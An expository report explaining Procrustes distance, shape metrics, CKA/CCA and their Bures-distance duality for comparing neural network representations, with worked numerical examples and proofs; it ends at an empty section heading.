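# Procrustes distance and generalized shape metrics for comparing neural network representations

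## What is being compared when two networks' representations are compared?

Procrustes distance measures how differently two neural networks respond to the same inputs. It is one of the generalized shape metrics, a family that *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) adapted from statistical shape analysis. In that field, the shape of a set of landmark points is everything about their arrangement except position, orientation and overall size. For a neural network, the landmarks are its responses to a fixed list of inputs. Researchers use these metrics to compare artificial networks that differ in design or training, and brain regions, whose recorded activity fits the same format.

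### Activation matrices

An artificial neural network passes an input through a series of layers made up of units called neurons. Each neuron produces one number per input, its activation. To study the representation in one layer, a researcher runs M inputs (often several thousand test images) through the network and records the activations of the layer's N neurons in an activation matrix X, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Running the same inputs in the same order through a second network gives a matrix Y. Each matrix represents a cloud of M points in a space with one axis per neuron.

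Row 7 of X and row 7 of Y correspond to the same image, but their columns aren't matched this way, and the two matrices may have different numbers of columns.

Any distance between X and Y is a distance on those M inputs only. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) measured how much the choice of inputs can affect a comparison. They tested how well speech models reproduce the acoustic arrangement of vowels in fifteen languages. The gap of interest, between pre-trained models and simple spectral features, was 0.0545 on their similarity score. Replacing the vowel categories in the rows with the same number of others moved that gap by 0.146 on average. Their default score was not a shape metric, but a shape metric is also computed on whatever rows it is given.

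### A permuted copy

Suppose a network has two neurons in its hidden layer, and someone makes a copy in which those neurons have swapped places, along with all their connections. Three inputs give these activations:

| | Original, neuron 1 | Original, neuron 2 | Copy, neuron 1 | Copy, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Input 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Input 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

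The copy computes exactly what the original computes. A network with one hidden layer, of the kind that Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, analyse, has the form

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ σ(uⱼ·x + bⱼ).

Neuron j weights the input x by uⱼ, adds a constant bⱼ, applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, and multiplies the result by output weights vⱼ. The network sums these contributions, so the order of the neurons does not affect its output.

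Raw Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the two matrices' corresponding entries. The distance between the original and its copy is √28, or about 5.3. The distance between the original and a broken network whose neurons both output 2 for every input is only √10, or about 3.2. The original is therefore closer to a network that responds identically to every input than to its own copy. Duong, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Representational Dissimilarity Metric Spaces for Stochastic Neural Networks*, call the raw distance "nearly always useless".

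Starting two networks from the same random weights and training them in almost the same way does not keep their axes aligned. He, Williams and Harvey (2026), in *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, tested this with ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. They trained copies from one random seed, varied only the strength of the noise added to the training images, and recorded the responses of an early layer to 10,000 clean test images. After they rotated the representations into the best match, the networks lay along a smooth path in order of noise strength, but without the rotation this order disappeared.

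### Nuisance transformations

The remedy is to decide in advance which changes to an activation matrix should not count as differences. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (Harvey, Larsen and Williams, 2023) calls these changes nuisance transformations. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists six groups that recur in the literature. The table shows how each group affects the distances between points in the cloud and the angles between them as seen from the origin.

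| Transformation | Effect on the cloud of points | Distances | Angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Reorders the axes | Same | Same |
| Orthogonal | Rotates or reflects the cloud; includes permutations | Same | Same |
| Translation | Shifts the whole cloud | Same | Change |
| Isotropic scaling | Enlarges or shrinks the cloud evenly | All change by one factor | Same |
| Invertible linear | Can also stretch and shear; includes orthogonal | Change | Change |
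| Affine | Invertible linear plus translation | Change | Change |

An orthogonal transformation multiplies the activation matrix by a square matrix Q that satisfies QᵀQ = I, where ᵀ swaps rows with columns and I is the identity matrix. A quarter turn sends the response (2, −1) to (1, 2) and preserves its length, √5. Swapping two neurons is a reflection, so an orthogonal transformation also maps the original to the permuted copy. Most orthogonal transformations mix neurons as well as reordering them. After a 45-degree turn, for example, each new axis is an equal blend of two old neurons.

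If the next layer begins with a linear map, that map can undo any invertible linear change in its input, which suggests that a comparison should ignore all such changes. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) objects that this ignores too much. It proves that a score unaffected by every invertible linear change cannot distinguish between any two full-rank representations with at least as many neurons as inputs. It also points out that stretching a representation affects training, because gradient descent learns first along the directions of largest variance, and that networks trained from different random starts develop similar high-variance directions. Rotation raises neither problem, and the paper recommends ignoring rotations, reflections and overall scale.

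A network's function does not determine a single set of transformations that a comparison should ignore, because different parts of the network can be changed in different ways without altering the function. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) identifies the changes that preserve the function of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, when the surrounding weights compensate. In a feed-forward layer with the common GELU nonlinearity, the neurons can only be reordered. The residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output, can be rotated or reflected if the model normalises it by its length alone. The linear projections inside an attention head can be transformed by any invertible map.

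Some weight changes preserve a network's function but alter the geometry of its representation. For example, a ReLU neuron passes positive values and blocks negative ones, so if its incoming weights and bias are doubled and its outgoing weights are halved, the network's output stays the same while the neuron's column of X doubles. Theiss and colleagues constructed networks that compute exactly the same function although their tables of similarities between inputs are nearly uncorrelated. The distance between these networks would be large under a metric that ignores only rotations and reflections.

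Evidence also suggests that ignoring rotation discards real information about the networks. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that the individual neuron axes of different networks agree more than expected by chance. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) likewise concludes that the choice of axes matters, though no single set of axes is necessary for good accuracy. Treating rotation as irrelevant is therefore a choice about what to study, usually the population of neurons rather than single neurons.

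### The matrices behind the distances

Translation is the easiest nuisance to remove. Centring subtracts each column's mean, so a neuron's baseline activity no longer matters. Neuron 1 of the original, with activations 4, 2 and 0, becomes 2, 0 and −2. In matrix form, centring replaces X with CX, where C = I − (1/M)11ᵀ and 1 is a column of ones. The centred original has rows (2, −1), (0, 1) and (−2, 0), and the centred copy has the same rows with their entries swapped. From here on, X and Y stand for centred matrices.

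The covariance matrix XᵀX has one row and one column per neuron and records how the neurons vary together. In the example its rows are (8, −2) and (−2, 2). The 8 is neuron 1 multiplied by itself and summed over inputs: 4 + 0 + 4. (A textbook covariance divides these sums by the number of inputs, or by one less. Harvey and colleagues leave the division out, and so do the formulas below unless they state otherwise.)

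The cross-covariance XᵀY does the same across two networks. For the original and its copy, its rows are (−2, 8) and (2, −2). The largest entry, 8, is for neuron 1 of the original and neuron 2 of the copy. The cross-covariance therefore contains the information needed to match the two networks.

Singular values sum up a matrix independently of its axes. Every matrix acts on space as a rotation or reflection, then a stretch along perpendicular axes, then another rotation or reflection. The stretch factors are its singular values. Two norms, or measures of a matrix's size, follow from them:

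- The nuclear norm ‖A‖∗ is the sum of the singular values.
- The Frobenius norm ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares, which also equals the root of the sum of all squared entries.

A matrix with 3 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has singular values 4 and 3, nuclear norm 7 and Frobenius norm 5. Multiplying a matrix by a rotation on either side changes neither norm. The cross-covariance of the original and its copy has singular values of about 8.6 and 1.4, so its nuclear norm is 10 and its Frobenius norm is √76, or about 8.7. A nuclear norm of 10 is the largest possible for the cross-covariance of two clouds of this size, because ‖X‖² and ‖Y‖² are both 10.

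The kernel matrix K = XXᵀ has one row and one column per input. Its entries are inner products between responses: multiply two rows of X neuron by neuron and add. For the original this gives

| K | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 5 | −1 | −4 |
| Input 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Input 3 | −4 | 0 | 4 |

The copy has the same kernel matrix because each entry is a sum over neurons, and their order doesn't affect the sum. Rotating X by any Q also leaves the kernel matrix unchanged, because (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. The kernel matrix still determines every distance within the cloud. The squared distance between the responses to inputs i and j is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ, which is 5 + 1 + 2 = 8 for inputs 1 and 2.

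### Aligning neurons or comparing inputs

There are two ways to compare these matrices. One is to find a map from the neurons of one network to those of the other and score the match. The other is to build a table of relations among the inputs separately for each network and then compare the tables, which doesn't require matching neurons between the networks.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) takes the first course. A common summary is the mean canonical correlation,

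CCA(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ ρᵢ,

where n is the smaller number of neurons and ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on are the correlations between the best-matched pairs of directions in the two clouds, each pair uncorrelated with the earlier ones. CCA ignores every invertible linear change, so it runs into the objection that Kornblith and colleagues raised. The toy example is small enough to show it. Centring confines each column of three numbers to a plane, and two neurons that are not multiples of each other span that plane. Any two such networks therefore have a CCA of exactly 1.

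Centered kernel alignment (CKA) takes the second course. Its linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

which is the cosine of the angle between the two kernel matrices, read as long lists of numbers. The permuted copy scores 76/76 = 1. If neuron 1 of the copy responded three times as strongly, CKA would fall to about 0.75, while CCA would stay at 1. An older relative from neuroscience, representational similarity analysis (RSA), correlates tables of distances between inputs.

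The strategies are not sharply distinct. The numerator of CKA contains only covariances between neurons, but it equals the inner product of the two kernel matrices. Kornblith and colleagues use this identity to introduce CKA. In the example, the squared entries of the cross-covariance and the squared entries of K both sum to 76.

### What a shape metric measures

CKA and CCA are similarity scores, and a score need not behave like a distance. A metric d, or true distance, has to meet three conditions for all X, Y and Z:

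- Equivalence: d(X, Y) = 0 exactly when X and Y are equivalent.
- Symmetry: d(X, Y) = d(Y, X).
- Triangle inequality: d(X, Z) ≤ d(X, Y) + d(Y, Z), a property on which many clustering methods rely.

A popular way to compare models with brains is to predict one network's activations from the other's by linear regression. This doesn't give a metric, which must be symmetric, because the quality of the fit depends on which network is used as the predictor.

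The first condition uses "equivalent" in place of the usual "identical". Williams and colleagues count two activation matrices as equivalent when a permitted transformation turns one into the other. All matrices equivalent to X form a class, which the metric treats as one point. If rotations and reflections are permitted, the original, its permuted copy and every rotated version of either are the same point.

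A shape metric answers one question: how much difference is left after the removal of every difference declared irrelevant? For Procrustes distance the answer is

d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YQ‖,

where the minimum runs over all orthogonal Q. For the permuted copy, the Q that swaps the neurons brings the distance to zero. In general the best Q has an exact formula, which comes from the singular values and directions of the cross-covariance.

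### Notation

Papers in this area use the letter alpha for unrelated quantities. In Williams and colleagues, alpha runs from 0 to 1 and controls whitening, a preprocessing step that removes correlations between neurons and evens out their variances. This report calls it the whitening parameter a, where a = 1 means no whitening and a = 0 means full whitening. In Duong and colleagues, who study networks with noisy responses, alpha runs from 0 to 2 and weights the average responses against the covariance of the noise. This report calls it the mean weight w, where w = 2 uses only the averages. *Comparing Noisy Neural Population Dynamics Using Optimal Transport Distances* (Nejatbakhsh, Geadah and colleagues, 2024) uses the same range but reverses the direction of the weighting, so w equals 2 minus its alpha.

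*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) uses the letter a for a penalty on a linear decoder rather than for the whitening parameter. Its a = 1 can correspond to CCA, where the whitening parameter would be 0.

Papers also differ in how they lay out and scale their matrices. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) puts neurons in the rows and inputs in the columns, and the Procrustes distance it reports is the square of the one defined above. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) divides each kernel matrix by its number of neurons. This scaling cancels in CKA, which is a ratio, but it changes any distance computed directly between kernel matrices.

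## How is the best rotation found, and what distances follow from it?

Psychologists had to find the best rotation decades before anyone compared neural networks. They use factor analysis to explain people's scores on many tests by a few underlying factors, recorded in a table with one row per test and one column per factor. The scores do not fix the orientation of the factors, so a rotated table fits them equally well. To check whether two studies found the same factors, a psychologist first has to rotate one table to match the other as closely as possible, which is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Procrustes was a bandit in Greek myth who stretched his victims or cut off their limbs to make them fit his bed, but the orthogonal version of the problem allows only rotations and reflections.

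Peter Schönemann solved the problem in his 1964 thesis and published the solution in 1966. The psychologist Ten Berge also credits Green, Kristof, Cliff, and Fischer and Roppert. Unlike Green's 1952 solution, Schönemann's does not require matrices of full column rank, in which no column is a linear combination of the others. This matters for neural networks because a centred activation matrix lacks full column rank whenever the layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs.

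The definition of shape behind these metrics, which leaves out position, orientation and size, comes from the statistician David Kendall, who introduced a theory of shape in 1977. Kendall (1989), in *A Survey of the Statistical Theory of Shape*, sketches applications in archaeology, astronomy, geography and physical chemistry. Three landmarks in a plane form a triangle, and two numbers, such as two of its angles, are enough to describe its shape. More generally, *Shape Space and Distances*, a condensed chapter on the subject, counts the numbers needed for M landmarks in N dimensions as

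MN − N − 1 − N(N − 1)/2.

Of the numbers removed, N describe position, one describes size and the rest describe orientation. Kendall's shape space is the set of all the resulting shapes. Each landmark has two or three coordinates on a physical object, but in a network layer it has one per neuron, often hundreds.

### Solving for the rotation

Let X and Y be centred activation matrices, each with M inputs and N neurons. The task is to choose the orthogonal Q that makes ‖X − YQ‖ as small as possible. Squaring the norm does not change which Q is best, and it makes the algebra easier. The trace of a square matrix, written tr, is the sum of its diagonal entries, and ‖A‖² = tr(AᵀA) for any matrix A. Expanding the square gives

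‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖YQ‖² − 2 tr(XᵀYQ).

An orthogonal transformation preserves lengths, so ‖YQ‖ = ‖Y‖, and only the last term depends on Q. The best Q therefore maximises tr(XᵀYQ). This trace is the inner product between the response in X and the rotated response in Y, summed over all inputs. It is large when the two responses to each input lie in the same direction from the origin.

The next step is to write the cross-covariance in terms of its singular values:

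XᵀY = USVᵀ.

Here U and V are orthogonal, and S is a diagonal matrix that holds the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on. Moving the first factor of a product to the end leaves its trace unchanged, so

tr(XᵀYQ) = tr(USVᵀQ) = tr(SVᵀQU) = Σᵢ σᵢzᵢᵢ,

where the zᵢᵢ are the diagonal entries of Z = VᵀQU. As a product of orthogonal matrices, Z is itself orthogonal. Each of its columns has length 1, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The singular values are never negative, which means that the sum is largest when every zᵢᵢ equals 1, that is, when Z is the identity matrix. Solving VᵀQU = I gives the answer:

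Q = VUᵀ, with tr(XᵀYQ) = Σᵢ σᵢ = ‖XᵀY‖∗.

The nuclear norm of the cross-covariance is thus the greatest overlap that any rotation or reflection can achieve. (The lemma in Williams and colleagues prints the solution as UVᵀ, but the proof below it correctly arrives at VUᵀ.)

Geometrically, the transposed cross-covariance, YᵀX = VSUᵀ, combines an orthogonal transformation, a stretch and another orthogonal transformation. Setting every stretch factor to 1 leaves the best rotation, VUᵀ.

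If some singular values are zero, the corresponding diagonal entries of Z do not affect the sum, so several choices of Q give the same minimum distance. This always happens when a layer has more neurons than inputs. A researcher who wants to interpret the alignment itself, for example by asking which neurons of one network Q combines to match a neuron of the other, should check that the data determine a unique Q.

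The calculation needs no search over rotations. Each of the N² entries of the cross-covariance is a sum of M products, and the singular value decomposition takes on the order of N³ operations, so the running time is O(MN² + N³). With M = 10,000 inputs and N = 500 neurons, the first term is 2.5 billion and the second is 125 million, so most of the work is building the cross-covariance.

### An example by hand

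Take two networks with two neurons each and four inputs. The first two columns of the table give their responses, which are already centred.

| | X | Y | YQ | X − YQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Input 2 | (−2, 0) | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Input 3 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Input 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |

The points of X form a cross with one long bar and one short bar. The points of Y form a cross with equal bars, and its orientation differs. The cross-covariance XᵀY has rows (0, 4) and (−2, 0), so its singular values are 4 and 2 and its nuclear norm is 6. Since ‖X‖² = 10 and ‖Y‖² = 4, the squared distance after alignment is

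10 + 4 − 2 × 6 = 2,

and the Procrustes distance is √2, or about 1.41. Before alignment the distance was √14, or about 3.74.

We can check this by rotating Y. With U = I, V, and therefore Q, has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Multiplying Y by this matrix turns each point a quarter turn clockwise and gives the third column of the table. Inputs 3 and 4 match exactly. Inputs 1 and 2 point in the right direction but are each one unit too short, which leaves a squared distance of 1 + 1 = 2. Using UVᵀ by mistake would turn Y anticlockwise and give the worst possible alignment, with a distance of √26.

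### Size, shape and angle

The derivation gives Procrustes distance in closed form:

d(X, Y) = √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗).

The angular shape distance needs no further optimisation. The angle between two matrices, read as long lists of numbers, has cosine tr(XᵀY)/(‖X‖‖Y‖). Rotating Y changes only the numerator, so the Q that minimises the Euclidean distance also minimises the angle:

θ(X, Y) = arccos[‖XᵀY‖∗ / (‖X‖‖Y‖)].

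In the example the cosine is 6/√40, or 0.949, and the angle is 18.4 degrees. The angle cannot exceed 90 degrees, because the nuclear norm is never negative.

Substituting the cosine into the formula for Procrustes distance turns it into the law of cosines from school geometry:

d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖X‖‖Y‖ cos θ.

Procrustes distance therefore combines a difference in size with a difference in shape, which is why shape analysts call it the size-and-shape distance. If every response in the second network were three times as strong, the angle would still be 18.4 degrees, but the Procrustes distance would rise from √2, or 1.41, to √10, or 3.16. The distance is smallest when Y is scaled by 1.5, where it falls to 1. Doubling the responses would leave the distance at √2, because scales of 1 and 2 are equally far from 1.5.

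To remove size altogether, divide each centred matrix by its own Frobenius norm. Kendall called the result a pre-shape. All pre-shapes have norm 1, so they lie on a sphere in a space with MN dimensions. Rotating a pre-shape moves it around on this sphere, and the set of positions it can reach is its shape. The angular distance is the shortest arc along the sphere between two such sets, while Procrustes distance, applied to the normalised matrices, is the straight chord beneath that arc. Harvey and colleagues state the relation as

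cos θ(X, Y) = 1 − ½ d(X/‖X‖, Y/‖Y‖)².

In the example the normalised distance is about 0.320, and 1 − 0.320²/2 gives back 0.949.

Shape analysts also use the full Procrustes distance, which chooses the best scale for one of the two pre-shapes as well as the best rotation. The table lists the size-free distances with their names from *Shape Space and Distances*.

| Distance | Formula | Largest possible value | Value in the example |
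|---|---|---|---|
| Full Procrustes | sin θ | 1 | 0.3162 |
| Partial Procrustes (the chord) | 2 sin(θ/2) | √2 | 0.3204 |
| Riemannian (the arc) | θ, in radians | π/2 | 0.3218 |

For similar shapes, the choice of distance hardly matters, because the differences between these distances shrink with the cube of the distance. It matters more for networks that are nearly unrelated. The names can confuse readers, because *Shape Space and Distances* uses "Procrustes distance" for the angle θ, while Harvey and colleagues use it for the size-and-shape distance d, as the formulas here do.

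### Why reflections are allowed

Kendall's theory ignores rotations but not reflections, so a left shoe and a right shoe have different shapes. But swapping two neurons is a reflection, so Harvey and colleagues ignore reflections too when comparing neural representations.

The permuted copy from the previous section shows how much this matters. An orthogonal matrix is a rotation if its determinant is +1 and involves a reflection if its determinant is −1. Williams and colleagues describe the change needed when only rotations are permitted: if the determinant of XᵀY is negative, subtract the smallest singular value instead of adding it. For the original network and its copy, the determinant is −12 and the singular values are about 8.6 and 1.4. The greatest overlap falls from 10 to about 7.2, and the distance becomes

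√(10 + 10 − 2 × 7.2) ≈ 2.4.

A rotation-only metric would thus give a nonzero distance between a network and a copy with its neurons reordered. The restriction to rotations affects only the smallest singular value, so it makes no difference when that value is zero. A cloud of points that leaves one dimension unused can be reflected by rotating it through that dimension, as a paper cut-out can be flipped over on a table.

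### The same distance from kernel matrices

Procrustes distance matches neurons between networks. Harvey and colleagues proved that it also belongs to the family of methods that compare tables of relations between inputs, because it can be calculated from the kernel matrices K_X = XXᵀ and K_Y = YYᵀ alone.

Kernel matrices are positive semidefinite, meaning that they are symmetric and have no negative eigenvalues. (An eigenvalue of a matrix is the factor by which it stretches a vector whose direction it preserves or reverses.) Every such matrix K has a unique positive semidefinite square root K^½, which gives K when multiplied by itself. The fidelity of two kernel matrices is

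F(K_X, K_Y) = tr[(K_X^½ K_Y K_X^½)^½],

and the Bures distance and normalized Bures similarity (NBS) are

B(K_X, K_Y) = √(tr K_X + tr K_Y − 2F(K_X, K_Y)),

NBS(K_X, K_Y) = F(K_X, K_Y) / √(tr K_X · tr K_Y).

The duality theorem consists of two equalities:

B(K_X, K_Y) = d(X, Y) and NBS(K_X, K_Y) = cos θ(X, Y).

The formulas have the same form as those for d and cos θ, so the proof only has to show that their corresponding parts are equal. The trace of K_X is ‖X‖², because its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the rows of X. The same holds for Y. The remaining step is to show that the fidelity equals the nuclear norm of the cross-covariance.

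The proof uses the fact that PR and RP have the same nonzero eigenvalues. If PRv = λv for some nonzero λ and nonzero v, then multiplying both sides by R gives RP(Rv) = λ(Rv), and Rv cannot be zero because PRv is not. So λ is also an eigenvalue of RP. Swapping P and R proves the converse. Repeated nonzero eigenvalues occur the same number of times in both products.

The singular values of XᵀY are the square roots of the eigenvalues of XᵀYYᵀX. Moving the final X to the front gives XXᵀYYᵀ, which is K_X K_Y. Since K_X = K_X^½ K_X^½, moving one factor of K_X^½ to the end gives K_X^½ K_Y K_X^½. Both moves preserve the nonzero eigenvalues, so all three matrices have the same ones. The sum of their square roots is ‖XᵀY‖∗ for the first matrix and F(K_X, K_Y) for the last, so these two quantities are equal.

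In the four-input example, both kernel matrices split into separate blocks for inputs 1 and 2 and for inputs 3 and 4:

| | Block for inputs 1 and 2 | Nonzero eigenvalue | Block for inputs 3 and 4 | Nonzero eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K_X | (4, −4), (−4, 4) | 8 | (1, −1), (−1, 1) | 2 |
| K_Y | (1, −1), (−1, 1) | 2 | (1, −1), (−1, 1) | 2 |

Each pair of matching eigenvalues shares an eigenvector, so the fidelity is √(8 × 2) + √(2 × 2) = 6. This equals the nuclear norm found earlier, and the Bures distance is again √2, this time calculated without finding a rotation of neurons.

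The equality also has a more intuitive explanation. Many activation matrices have the kernel matrix K_Y, and those with N neurons all differ from Y by an orthogonal transformation. Choosing the best Q therefore means choosing the one nearest to X. *On the Bures-Wasserstein distance between positive definite matrices* (Bhatia, Jain and Lim, 2017) proves that the Bures distance is this minimum over matrix factors. *Quadratic Wasserstein transport for elliptical distributions* (2026) uses the same identity to choose among the possible factors of a covariance matrix.

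Mathematicians knew most of this result before neural network researchers did. Masarotto, Panaretos and Zemel (2018), in *Procrustes Metrics on Covariance Operators and Optimal Transportation of Gaussian Processes*, note that Procrustes distance depends only on the matrices of inner products between landmarks. They worked with infinite-dimensional covariances, following earlier research that used a Procrustes metric to compare the phonetics of Romance languages. Harvey and colleagues cite this work and suggest that researchers on neural representations overlooked it because it used technical language and addressed different problems. Their contribution was to connect shape distance with NBS, which other researchers had separately proposed as a score for neural networks.

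The theorem limits what Procrustes distance can detect. The distance between two networks is zero exactly when their centred kernel matrices are equal, or equivalently when the responses to each pair of inputs are the same distance apart in both networks. The metric therefore cannot detect differences in individual neurons that leave the kernel matrix unchanged. Harvey and colleagues think that other similarity measures generally lack this double interpretation, but they leave open whether similar dualities exist. In a shorter account, they add that the result extends to nonlinear kernels, which replace the inner product with another measure of similarity between responses.

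### Optimal transport and quantum states

In optimal transport theory, the Bures distance is also called the 2-Wasserstein distance. The problem there is to rearrange one distribution of mass into another so that the average squared distance the mass travels is as small as possible. For Gaussian distributions with mean zero, the square root of this minimum is the Bures distance between their covariance matrices.

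Bhatia and colleagues prove this by pairing a random vector x, with covariance A, and a random vector y, with covariance B. The average squared distance between them is tr A + tr B − 2 tr C, where C holds the covariances between the entries of x and those of y. Since A and B are fixed, this average is smallest when tr C is largest. The joint covariance of x and y must be positive semidefinite, and under that constraint the largest tr C can be is the fidelity of A and B.

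For neural networks, the two covariance matrices are K_X and K_Y, so each draw from a Gaussian is a list of M numbers, one per input, like a column of an activation matrix, which lists one neuron's responses to all the inputs. In the worked example, the first Gaussian has variance 8 along the direction that contrasts input 1 with input 2, and the second has variance 2. The optimal transport plan halves every value along that direction, which moves the values by an average squared distance of 8/4 = 2. Along the direction that contrasts input 3 with input 4, both variances are 2, so no movement is needed. The total is therefore 2, which is the squared Procrustes distance.

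Quantum physicists know the equality between fidelity and greatest overlap as Uhlmann's theorem. They describe a quantum state by a density matrix, a positive semidefinite matrix whose trace is 1, and use fidelity to measure how hard two states are to tell apart. Dividing a kernel matrix by its trace gives it the form of a density matrix, and NBS is then simply the fidelity. In the notation used here, the theorem reads

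F(K_X, K_Y) = max |tr(XᵀY)|,

where the maximum runs over all X and Y with the given kernel matrices and a common number of columns. The number of columns makes no difference as long as it is at least the larger of the two kernel matrices' ranks. Formulas from this literature need some care, since quantum information theorists often define the Bures distance between density matrices as √(1 − F), which is smaller than B by a factor of √2.

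### Networks of unequal width

The original definition of Procrustes distance requires X and Y to have the same number of columns, because multiplying by a square Q does not change that number. This is a serious restriction in practice, since networks come in different sizes and neuroscientists rarely record the same number of neurons in two animals. To give the matrices the same width, Williams and colleagues proposed either adding columns of zeros to the narrower one or using principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the neurons with a chosen number of directions along which the responses vary most.

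Harvey and colleagues show that neither step is necessary. If X has N_X columns and Y has N_Y, the cross-covariance is an N_X-by-N_Y matrix, which still has singular values and a nuclear norm, so the closed formulas for d and θ work unchanged. The kernel matrices are M by M regardless of the number of neurons, and the Bures distance is a true metric on such matrices, so the extended distances are also metrics and satisfy the triangle inequality.

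Zero-padding gives the same answer because the extra columns of zeros leave ‖X‖, ‖Y‖ and the nonzero singular values of the cross-covariance unchanged. Padding places the smaller point cloud in a linear subspace of the larger space, and the rotation can then take place in the larger space.

Reducing dimensions with PCA can change both the distance and the angle. Suppose X from the worked example is compared with a network that has a single neuron, whose responses to the four inputs are 1, −1, 0 and 0. The cross-covariance has one singular value, 4, and the second network's squared norm is 2. The squared distance is 10 + 2 − 8 = 4, so the distance is 2, and the angle is 26.6 degrees. If PCA first reduces X to one dimension, only neuron 1's responses remain. These are 2, −2, 0 and 0, exactly twice the other network's responses. The distance falls to √2 and the angle to zero, because PCA has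 discarded the only difference in shape, which was that the first network responds differently to inputs 3 and 4.

PCA avoids this loss if it keeps every direction in which the responses vary, because it then only rotates the cloud. Keeping fewer directions can be a reasonable way to save computation, but the result is a distance between the reduced representations. For wide layers, the duality gives an exact distance from the kernel matrices instead. Building these matrices takes on the order of M²N operations and comparing them takes M³, so this method needs less computation when neurons outnumber inputs. For 1,000 inputs and 50,000 neurons, M²N is 50 billion, while the N³ term of the usual method is 125 trillion.

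The kernel form also makes it possible to compare the infinitely wide layers studied in deep learning theory, for which a rotation matrix would have infinitely many rows. Raw distances are unsuitable here because they grow with the size of the data. For example, listing every input twice multiplies Procrustes distance by √2. Harvey and colleagues therefore divide by √(MN). As a layer gains neurons drawn from a common population, XXᵀ/N approaches a fixed M-by-M matrix, so the normalised distance also converges. If the number of inputs grows while the layer size stays fixed, XᵀX/M, YᵀY/M and XᵀY/M approach fixed matrices, and the nuclear-norm formula gives the limiting distance.

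## When does aligning two representations give a true distance, and why does that matter?

Procrustes distance minimises over rotations and reflections. The same recipe works for other sets of permitted alignments, but not for all of them. Williams and colleagues proved that it gives a metric whenever the set of alignments, G, meets two requirements:

- G is a group. It contains the identity, which changes nothing, and the inverse of each of its members. Applying two members in succession always has the same effect as applying a single member.
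- Every member T preserves distances, so that ‖XT − YT‖ = ‖X − Y‖ for all X and Y. Mathematicians call such a transformation an isometry.

Under these requirements, Proposition 1 states that

d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YT‖

is a metric, where the minimum runs over all T in G. Proposition 2 makes the same claim for angles. If X and Y each have Frobenius norm 1, then

θ(X, Y) = min arccos tr(XᵀYT)

is also a metric. In both cases X and Y count as equivalent when X = YT for some T in G.

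The linear transformations that preserve distances are the orthogonal ones, so G must be the full orthogonal group or a subgroup of it. The full group gives Procrustes distance and the angular shape distance. The smallest subgroup contains only the identity and gives raw Euclidean distance. Each network's matrix can be preprocessed first, for example by centring or whitening, as long as the preprocessing does not depend on the other network.

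### The proof

Equivalence is immediate: the smallest value of ‖X − YT‖ is zero exactly when some T in G turns Y into X.

To show symmetry, let T be the best alignment of Y to X. Multiplying X and YT by T⁻¹ preserves the distance between them, so ‖X − YT‖ = ‖XT⁻¹ − Y‖. Because G contains T⁻¹, the best alignment of X to Y gives a distance no larger than this, so d(Y, X) ≤ d(X, Y). Swapping X and Y gives the opposite inequality, so the two distances are equal.

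The triangle inequality involves a third network, Z. Let A be the best alignment of Z to X, and B the best alignment of Y to Z.

| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| d(X, Y) ≤ ‖X − YBA‖ | Group property: BA belongs to G, so the best alignment of Y to X does at least as well as BA |
| ≤ ‖X − ZA‖ + ‖ZA − YBA‖ | Ordinary triangle inequality for Euclidean distance, with a stop at ZA |
| = ‖X − ZA‖ + ‖Z − YB‖ | Distance preservation: A moves Z and YB together without changing the gap between them |
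| = d(X, Z) + d(Z, Y) | A and B are the best alignments |

The same four steps prove Proposition 2, provided that ordinary angles satisfy the triangle inequality. To check this, treat the three matrices as long lists of numbers, that is, as unit vectors x, y and z. Let φ be the angle between x and z, and ψ the angle between z and y. Then

x = z cos φ + u sin φ and y = z cos ψ + v sin ψ,

where u and v are unit vectors perpendicular to z. Multiplying out gives

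x·y = cos φ cos ψ + (u·v) sin φ sin ψ ≥ cos φ cos ψ − sin φ sin ψ = cos(φ + ψ),

because u·v is never below −1. The cosine falls as an angle grows from 0 to 180 degrees, so the angle between x and y is at most φ + ψ.

Equivalence is the easiest of a metric's three conditions to satisfy. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) notes that a measure lacking only this condition becomes a true distance once any two representations at distance zero count as equivalent. Redefining equivalence in this way cannot fix a measure that violates the triangle inequality.

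### Alignments that break the requirements

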